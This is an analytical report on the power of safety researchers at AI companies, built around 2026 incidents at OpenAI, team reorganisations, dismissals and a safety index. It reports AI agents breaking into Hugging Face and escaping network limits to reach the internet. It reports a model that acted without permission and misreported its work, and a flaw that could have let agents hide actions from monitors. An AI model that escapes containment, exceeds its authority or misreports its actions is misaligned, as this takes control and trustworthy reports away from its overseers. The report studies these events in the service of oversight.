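The Hugging Face break-in shows that warnings may achieve little. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took offline the software service that the agents had compromised and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders in charge of the response still missed the significance of the messages the agents were exchanging. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke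 into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much broader response after the break-in. The company stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet, then restarted these tasks one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

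OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. It therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown.

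Here a company rule seems to have worked much as its supporters would hope. A finding by the technical staff triggered a rule that OpenAI had written in advance, and the company changed its plans within about a day. OpenAI also acted before it was sure, since it did not rate Astra as Critical until 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. It is unclear whether executives would have acted as quickly in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

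OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the test for release under its framework. It cited supporting results, including a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident in which an earlier model went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The post is written in the company's name and does not identify who accepted the remaining risk. Under the framework, that decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated.

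Accounts of why OpenAI slowed down differ in emphasis. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to the model that escaped. According to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman attributed the decision more broadly, in the same interview, to research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment". If he was right, his researchers' findings influenced him even where no break-in had occurred. That would give them real but informal authority, which depends on the chief executive's willingness to listen.

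Researchers may also have influence because they can quit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. A company that needs scarce specialists has to consider what they will tolerate, whether or not its rules give them a vote. Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings, which could make a wave of resignations more expensive.

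OpenAI's new monitoring procedure may outlast the pauses. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts a worried researcher in a much better position than during the June test, because the people on call now need a reason to let an activity continue rather than a reason to stop it. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, which would be stronger still because nobody would have to take responsibility for halting an expensive run.

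OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". If the word "blocking" is accurate, a bad result now prevents the company's own employees from using a model. How much power this gives evaluators depends on who sets the pass mark and who can waive it.

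On 20 September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during a training run. The company stopped the run, then suspended training, testing and internal use of its most capable models where these involved tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

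The speed of this response suggests that the new procedures made a difference, since a security alert in June had not stopped the test. But OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

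### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

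Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI will use the same base model for further training.

This is the strongest example in the period of safety findings influencing a release. Internal tests found the problem, and the reports do not connect this particular model with a break-in. The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. OpenAI held the model back despite its improved performance, which was nearly the reverse of its decision in April 2025, when good results elsewhere outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

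The decision still doesn't prove that Jain or the evaluators could have stopped the launch against Altman's wishes. A company may ask its safety chief to explain a decision that other people made, and after that summer's events Altman may have needed no persuading. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* lists other pressures that would have made that week an awkward time to release a model that misreported its own actions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

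### Authority, incidents or fear of regulation

The companies made all of these decisions themselves, except for the Fable 5 order. The table gives the source of each problem and the company's stated reason for its response.

| Decision | Where the problem came from | Result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Staff had little time for tests, according to unnamed sources | Launch went ahead | None known |
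| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers' doubts, then users' experience | Launch, then withdrawal | Model flattered users |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | US government | Model offline for 18 days; new filters | Export-control order |
| Anthropic's rollback and freeze, February and April 2026 | Internal monitoring | Three days of training lost; changes frozen for a month | Faults in training |
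| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks' pause in some environments | Incidents |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Pause in training for release | Incident and research findings |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | Internal tests and expert assessments | Some work paused; release delayed | Company framework |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | 11-day pause | Incident |
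| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests | Release shelved | Company's safety bar |

Incidents best explain the timing of the largest pauses. OpenAI received a warning in June but let the test continue, made limited repairs in early July, and stopped a lot of work only after the break-in. If its researchers had already had the power to halt work, the June warning would have been a good time to use it. Anthropic's pauses also came after it discovered real intrusions. However, an incident can give researchers more influence afterwards by making executives more willing to believe them. The August response to Astra's test results and the decision on GPT-6.1 are consistent with that.

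The evidence that the companies acted out of fear of regulation is more circumstantial. Lawmakers were calling for new limits at the time of the August slowdown, including an AI Kill Switch Act described on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. EU enforcement began that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review. But OpenAI's first broad restrictions came straight after the July break-in, and neither company cites a law in its posts about the pauses. A company might not want to admit that it feared a regulator, but both name SB 53 when they explain their compliance documents, so the omission is some evidence against this motive.

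The law could also have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow Astra. OpenAI gave its own framework as the reason, and since January California's SB 53 has allowed the state to fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. Lawyers may have advised executives that ignoring the Critical threshold would be risky. But OpenAI's rule on Critical models is older than SB 53, and because it is in the *Preparedness Framework*, breaking it may not violate the law.

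A dated record of each decision would settle the question if it included the researchers' first warning, their recommendation, any legal advice, the executives' decision and the reasons for any difference between them. If researchers recommended shelving GPT-6.1 in early September and executives resisted for two weeks before agreeing, that would be good evidence of the researchers' authority. If executives had ignored similar findings until the Hugging Face break-in, the break-in would be the main reason they shelved the model. A cancellation the day after the legal department sent a memo about the Florida case would point to regulation.

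OpenAI probably has something like this, because it promises in its framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but outsiders can't see it. A company may not publish a system card or send a report to the EU's AI Office for a model it never brings to market, so the releases that researchers managed to stop could be the least documented outside the company.

### The decisions that stay private

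Public cases are a poor sample of the disagreements inside these companies. When safety staff win early, the company moves a launch date it hasn't yet announced, or adds a safeguard and ships the product on time. Nobody has much reason to mention a dispute that safety staff lost if nothing bad happened afterward. The tester's doubts about GPT-4o became public because the update failed after reaching millions of people, and OpenAI described the June advice about its agents because the agents later hacked another company.

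Even large pauses can be hard for outsiders to see as they happen. In mid-August, Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, almost certainly including when Axios published. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic had paused some environments and not whole models, but the Axios contrast would have misled readers about how differently the companies were behaving. Anthropic's post also described the February rollback, six months after it happened.

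Publicly known disputes can be a badly misleading guide to how often researchers prevail. In a hypothetical example, researchers at one company raise 20 serious objections in a year, and executives accept 5 and reject 15. The company publicises 4 of the accepted objections, and 1 of the rejected ones leaks. Outsiders see researchers winning 4 disputes out of 5, or 80%, when the true rate is 25%.

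The public record can also understate how often executives accept objections. Executives at another company might accept 15 of 20 objections but act so early that only 1 of the 15 becomes public, while 3 of the 5 rejected objections leak to journalists. Outsiders would see a success rate of 25% (1 ÷ 4) when the true rate is 75%. Judged only on the public record, this company would look much worse than the first one, whose executives don't listen to objections.

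Each company could publish yearly figures on how many times its safety staff recommended stopping or delaying a training run or a release, how often executives agreed, and how long the delays lasted. This would help more than further announcements of pauses, because companies choose which pauses to announce, and it wouldn't reveal anything about how their models work. An outside auditor would have to check the figures against the original recommendations, since a company could otherwise improve them by persuading researchers not to put their objections in writing.

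## Reorganisations, departures and employee accounts

Companies keep most of their internal disputes private, so outsiders have to rely on reporting lines and the accounts of people who leave. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has dissolved or rearranged several safety teams since 2024. Many of the people who left thought safety staff had too little influence over the company's models, and OpenAI says its latest changes give those staff more.

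### Five changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team. Goldman reported that some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the team never got it. The broken promise is better evidence of the team's weak standing than the dissolution, because it shows that the team was short of resources while it still had its leaders and a public mandate.

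OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work.) Meyer says the team, led by Miles Brundage, thought about policies to help both the company and society. By closing it, OpenAI lost a source of advice, but probably not much of its ability to test models.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. He resigned in July. Gizmodo guessed that Mission Alignment had been the successor to Superalignment. This may overstate the team's role, because OpenAI also had an Alignment team that did technical research on making models follow human intentions. Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, soon got a much bigger job.

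Glaese was promoted when OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had included tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first on an interim basis.

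News of the merger came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have prompted the merger. In his memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen attributed the merger to OpenAI training models faster and releasing them more often, which he said made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the Safety Advisory Group in spring 2025, also left in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

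The fifth change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. On 18 August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

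In both accounts, different senior people now handle different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so whether the team still exists depends partly on what counts as a team. OpenAI's spokesperson said these leaders all report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

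| Date | Team | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Leaders resigned; some researchers moved to other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Leader resigned; team closed |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Team closed; leader became chief futurist, then left in July |
| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Head left; safety teams now report to the vice-president of research and safety |
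| July 2026 | Preparedness | Separate leaders for each risk; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

The Next Web raised the concern that no single team now sees all the risks together. That is fair but slightly overstated, since Jain oversees all of the leaders and the Safety Advisory Group is still supposed to review their findings. A smaller problem is easier to demonstrate. The head of Preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Scandinaro has left that job, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't name a successor. If nobody replaced him, safety staff have one fewer formal route for changing the rules.

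### Closer access or less independence

OpenAI defends the merger by arguing that safety staff need to be involved before a model is finished. In a statement about Heidecke's departure, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is plausible, because someone who works alongside the people training a model can read the logs as they come in and object to a bad reward while it is still easy to change. A separate safety team may first see the model a few weeks before launch, after the company has spent the training budget and set a release date.

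The Next Web makes the related argument that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments gives this some support. The staff who flagged the faults worked on those environments, so they didn't need to convince another department that the faults were real.

The case against the merger rests on the chain of command. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. If Kestrel's evaluators want another month of tests and the research department wants to start its next model, both sides now take the argument to the same executives, whose own plans depend on the answer. Those executives may well be fair, but a worried evaluator also has to think about who sets the team's budget and who decides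 on promotions.

It is unclear how much independence the safety teams had before July. Stan notes that OpenAI had already moved its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead once in the previous two years, so the merger may have reduced the teams' independence less than the headlines implied.

Glaese's title combines safety with research, so she is a poor fit for the independent risk executive described in the EU's Code of Practice. That makes this part of the Code harder for OpenAI to satisfy through its safety teams. The company could meet the standard by giving the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but the independent post would then belong to the compliance staff, while the people who understand the safety tests would work for the research department.

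Later decisions fit OpenAI's argument better than its critics'. OpenAI slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 after the merger, whereas the GPT-4o update and the cybersecurity test that continued despite an alert came before it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened between the two periods and would have made executives more cautious however the company was organised. A better test would come if evaluators asked for a delay and research leaders objected during a quarter with no such incident.

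The merger also took time to settle. Axios, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI's alignment teams were going through a messy reorganisation that summer, as the company was learning that its models had escaped. Even a sensible new structure can weaken safety staff for a few months if people don't know whom to contact.

### Anthropic and the other companies

In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, into the Anthropic Institute, its public-facing body for studying AI's effects on society. This was roughly the opposite of OpenAI's decision to put safety staff under the people who build models.

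Moving the testing team from research to public outreach might help it publish uncomfortable findings, but it might also leave the team further from the people who plan training runs. The move alone is not evidence of either effect, because the testers had no right to make decisions in the first place. It matters more whether the team still gets early versions of models and whether its results reach the people who decide. Counting staff by department would also be misleading, because the count would show a loss for research and a gain for public outreach even if the same people were running the same tests as before.

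Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned early in 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not give a specific reason. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at the company. That could refer to a launch he tried to stop, or to compromises that most people face in most jobs. His account supports a general worry about pressure, but it doesn't show who won any particular argument.

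Entrepreneur also mentions departures from xAI, but a resignation isn't a change in how a company organises safety work. The well-documented reorganisations are OpenAI's, and they don't show whether researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have more or less power. Staff who never speak in public could be treated very well or very badly.

### Counting safety staff

The best-known count of safety staff is still Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety group shrank from about 30 people to about 16. By mid-2024 the company's global affairs team had grown from three people to 35. If both sets of figures are right, the safety group went from about ten times the size of the global affairs team to less than half its size.

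The reversal is striking, and these figures are about the closest public comparison of the two groups, but they differ in scope. The policy figures cover a whole department, while Kokotajlo's rough figures cover only people who worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI. OpenAI also had staff who worked on the safety of its existing products. Goldman says explicitly that such staff remained, and their numbers could have grown while the group Kokotajlo counted shrank.

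The count depends heavily on what is defined as safety work. Leike put Superalignment at about 20 people in an interview roughly six months before he left. Much of the company's other safety work at the time consisted of training models to be helpful and inoffensive, which also makes them easier to sell. Including this work would bring the count to much more than 30, and that count might have risen throughout 2024. But it would be a weaker measure of safety researchers' standing, since the commercial teams want much of that work done anyway.

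Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026, said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces her post. On her estimate, those companies have about 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total. The signatories may work in any department, so the figure measures concern among staff, not the size of safety teams. They may have turned to the government because they doubted they could slow their own company from the inside, or because one company can't slow its competitors.

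Lists of departures are even harder to interpret. Mint names ten other prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026 before David Robinson did. Three of them worked on safety, ethics or the long-term future: Heidecke, Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The other seven included the chief revenue officer, the chief marketing officer and the head of robotics. A company losing senior people from most departments will lose some from safety too. To show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast, someone would need to compare the share of each group that left.

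### What former staff say about power

Jan Leike's resignation statement is still the best-known complaint. He claimed that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Fortune (2025) reported that he had also been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders. Leike was one of the company's most senior safety researchers, so he could reach the people who made decisions. By his account, they listened to him but did something else. His team's shortage of computing power makes his account more credible, because the shortage doesn't depend on how he felt about the company.

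Kokotajlo's complaint about communications and lobbying staff is more unusual because it describes policy staff gaining power over safety researchers. He told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. If he was right, policy staff had acquired something close to a veto over safety researchers' papers, though not over models. Publishing is one of the few ways researchers without decision rights can put pressure on their employer, so losing it would also weaken their influence over other decisions.

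A proposed law could increase the pressure to soften or delay safety papers before it improves anything. While legislators are debating a bill, a company's own paper about a danger helps those who want the bill to be strict. Company lobbyists who oppose the bill would therefore have a good reason to ask for softer wording in the paper or a later publication date. When Kokotajlo spoke, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. He did not claim that anyone had held back a paper because of the bill, so this mechanism is possible but undocumented.

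Brundage's resignation two months later partly supports Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing. According to Obsolete, Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving. But Obsolete doesn't report that he blamed the lobbyists, and lawyers or research managers could have imposed the same limits.

Kokotajlo left in April 2024, so he probably relied on friends at the company for what happened between then and August. He said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, and that people seemed to be "individually giving up" rather than acting together. When he said that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had been consolidating power, he added that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. His claim about publishing deserves more weight than his claim about the executives, because publishing was part of his job as a governance researcher.

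Some authority seems to have belonged to particular people. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, was at one point the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with real power. OpenAI later moved him to another job. This is one anonymous opinion, and others at the company might have named someone else, but it fits what the *Preparedness Framework* shows about formal rights. If evaluators can only advise, their influence depends largely on whether their boss can influence the chief executive, and a single reshuffle can end it even if every team keeps its staff and name.

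Ryan Beiermeister's case shows how hard it is to work out why someone left. OpenAI fired her in early 2026 after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. CNN (2026) calls her one of the company's top safety executives. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The dispute was about what content ChatGPT should be allowed to produce, so even if her version is correct, it is evidence about misuse and content rules, not about researchers who test models for catastrophic risks.

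### Why leavers and stayers sound different

People who resign over safety are not a fair sample of safety staff. If all 14 people who left in Kokotajlo's figures felt ignored, and all 16 who stayed felt that executives listened to them, every public account would be negative even though most of the original group was satisfied. But some of the 16 may have been just as unhappy and stayed because they needed the salary or hoped to do more good there. Kokotajlo said that people who remained at the company were at risk of groupthink.

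For several years, until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Others who left quietly in those years may have had no complaints, or may have kept quiet because they needed the money, so their silence is very weak evidence. Kokotajlo's criticism is more credible because he gave up so much money to be free to make it, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the facts.

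Many of the people who left also share a view of AI that other experts reject. Goldman quotes the opposing case made in 2024 by researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, that AGI was decades away and that the safety community exaggerated its dangers. Anyone who agreed with them could think that an executive who overruled the Superalignment team showed good judgement. This disagreement matters less for the question of the team's standing, because if Leike lost most of his arguments, his team had little power whether or not he deserved to win.

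Company statements have the opposite bias. OpenAI would probably have told Kokotajlo that it was proud of its record whatever the truth was. Its admissions are more informative, such as its account of the GPT-4o update, which damaged its reputation by confirming the sort of thing its former staff had complained about. One specific admission like this is better evidence than several general statements from either side.

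### David Robinson and the boundary between the groups

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked in both policy and safety, so it matters which group he was speaking for.

News reports disagree about Robinson's job. According to Mint, OpenAI promoted him to lead its Safety Systems team in 2024. If that means the whole team, it can't be right, because Heidecke led it from 2024 until July 2026 and Jain took over from him. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls Robinson a "Safety Transparency Lead". That fits much better with his own account, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that he "led the writing of the safety reports" published with each major launch. The difference matters because the head of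 Safety Systems would have been responsible for the people who ran the tests, while Robinson was responsible for explaining the results.

According to Mint, he has a law degree from Yale, worked as a consultant in the White House's science office and spent a year as OpenAI's head of policy planning. He then oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

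Robinson falls between the two groups if staff are sorted by what they can change. He didn't run the tests or build the safeguards, so he was not a technical safety researcher. But he helped write the framework, which gave him real influence over safety. He seems to have had that influence because he could write rules, a skill more common among policy staff than among engineers. He came from the policy side and left because he thought the company wasn't careful enough, which is a good argument against treating the two groups as opponents.

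Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and that its culture starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. The company calls this approach iterative deployment, which means it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when something goes wrong. He thought advanced AI needed the kind of redundancy that engineers build into nuclear plants and aircraft, so that one failure can't cause a disaster. He also wanted new research on ensuring that models behave safely when nobody is watching them.

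Playtech reports that he considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that the workload left him too little time. A safety team that spends all its time on the next launch can do little to change how the company handles launches, even if nobody overrules it. The quotations in the press don't describe an executive refusing an evaluator's request for a delay, so they are better evidence of overwork than of vetoes.

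OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Robinson had his own interest in how the public received the essay, and he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention. According to Playtech, some people have accused employees who resign publicly of joining a coordinated campaign to turn the public against AI and encourage government intervention. The employees deny it. Robinson's use of a publicist is a reason to treat the essay, like OpenAI's reply, as an argument written to persuade, but it doesn't make the essay less accurate.

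### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had dealt with people outside the company in their work. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models *monitorable*, meaning people can still read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is planning something harmful. He and Korbak were lead authors on an influential paper about this, according to Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes.

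Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. He said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

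Balesni similarly said that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied leaking it. The three wrote in an open letter on 8 October that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The letter also addressed other suspicions, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers said they were not the source of a news article about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor model designs, and that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive about it.

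OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They did not describe the breach. They wrote that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

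Nobody outside the company can tell from this evidence who is right. OpenAI may have used an information policy as an excuse to remove three critics. It may instead have found serious misconduct that it can't describe without exposing private or confidential matters, as thezvi accepts is possible. Or the researchers may have done what colleagues had always done, just as managers were becoming stricter about it. The three hinted at this last explanation in their letter, writing that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and asking OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's reference to a further breach counts against this explanation, but only if the breach was as serious as the company says.

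It would help to know what information the researchers shared or opened, whether a written rule prohibited it at the time, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for doing the same. Critics have some reason to be suspicious, because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. But that earlier case is also disputed, and it can't establish what happened in this one.

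The dismissals affect researchers' standing whatever the motive. Before he lost his job, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This was good evidence that employees could criticise the company openly. His colleagues would now have to be fairly brave to write the same thing, because they don't know why he was dismissed. Wang said the lesson for staff was that working closely with outside groups could lose them their jobs. California's whistleblower rules protect reports to government authorities but not to METR, so an evaluator who confides in METR may have little legal protection.

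The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They did not ask for a veto over training or releases. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all three requests. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to distance itself from METR, but in November METR became one of its embedded assessors. Since assessors must involve the company when an unapproved employee contacts them, employees now have a clearer idea of which contacts are allowed, and less chance of getting a warning out without their managers knowing.

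## Safety scorecards and what they count

Former employees and the companies they left often contradict each other, and outsiders can seldom check either account. Scorecards make companies easier to compare because each scorecard applies the same questions to all of them. But they reduce the answers to a grade, and readers can easily forget whose work earned it. Two of the most detailed scorecards give companies no credit for hiring lobbyists, but both give a lot of credit for documents, which a company can improve without changing who decides what it trains or releases.

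### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as system cards, company policies, research papers and press reports. The institute also sent every company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned.

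Seven outside reviewers then graded whole domains, not single indicators. Each reviewer graded the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any one indicator contributed to a company's result.

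The table gives the overall results, four of the six domains, and one indicator, whether the company signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | B- | Signed |
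| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | Declined |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | D | No public stance |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D | Signed safety chapter |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- | No public stance |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- | Signed |

Every company except Meta did better on information sharing than on governance, and Meta got the same grade for both. We would expect this if companies find it easier to publish information than to make themselves accountable. The comparison is rough because the reviewers used a different grading scale for each domain.

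A signature on the Code is also a poor guide to the rest of a company's record. Mistral signed all of it and came last, while Meta refused and came fourth. Mistral had also signed the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework, but it has not published one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes a statement in which Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. This may explain some of Mistral's low grades, but not the missing framework.

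### Sorting the 37 indicators

We can see how much of the Index concerns safety researchers' authority if we sort its indicators by what a company would have to change to score better. The first class, documents and policy engagement, covers indicators on which a company could improve by publishing, signing or supporting something, or by rewriting its policies. The second, technical work, covers those that would require it to test its models, make them safer or do research. The third covers those that would require it to change who can make, challenge or overrule a decision.

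| Class | Indicators | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and policy engagement | Risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment in safety frameworks; existential safety strategy; military use; transparency and quality of whistleblowing policies; all ten on information sharing | 17 |
| Technical safety work | All six on risk assessment; four sets of benchmarks; protection against harmful fine-tuning; watermarking; privacy; response to incidents; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research | 17 |
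| Power over decisions | Risk governance; company structure; reporting culture and whistleblowing record | 3 |

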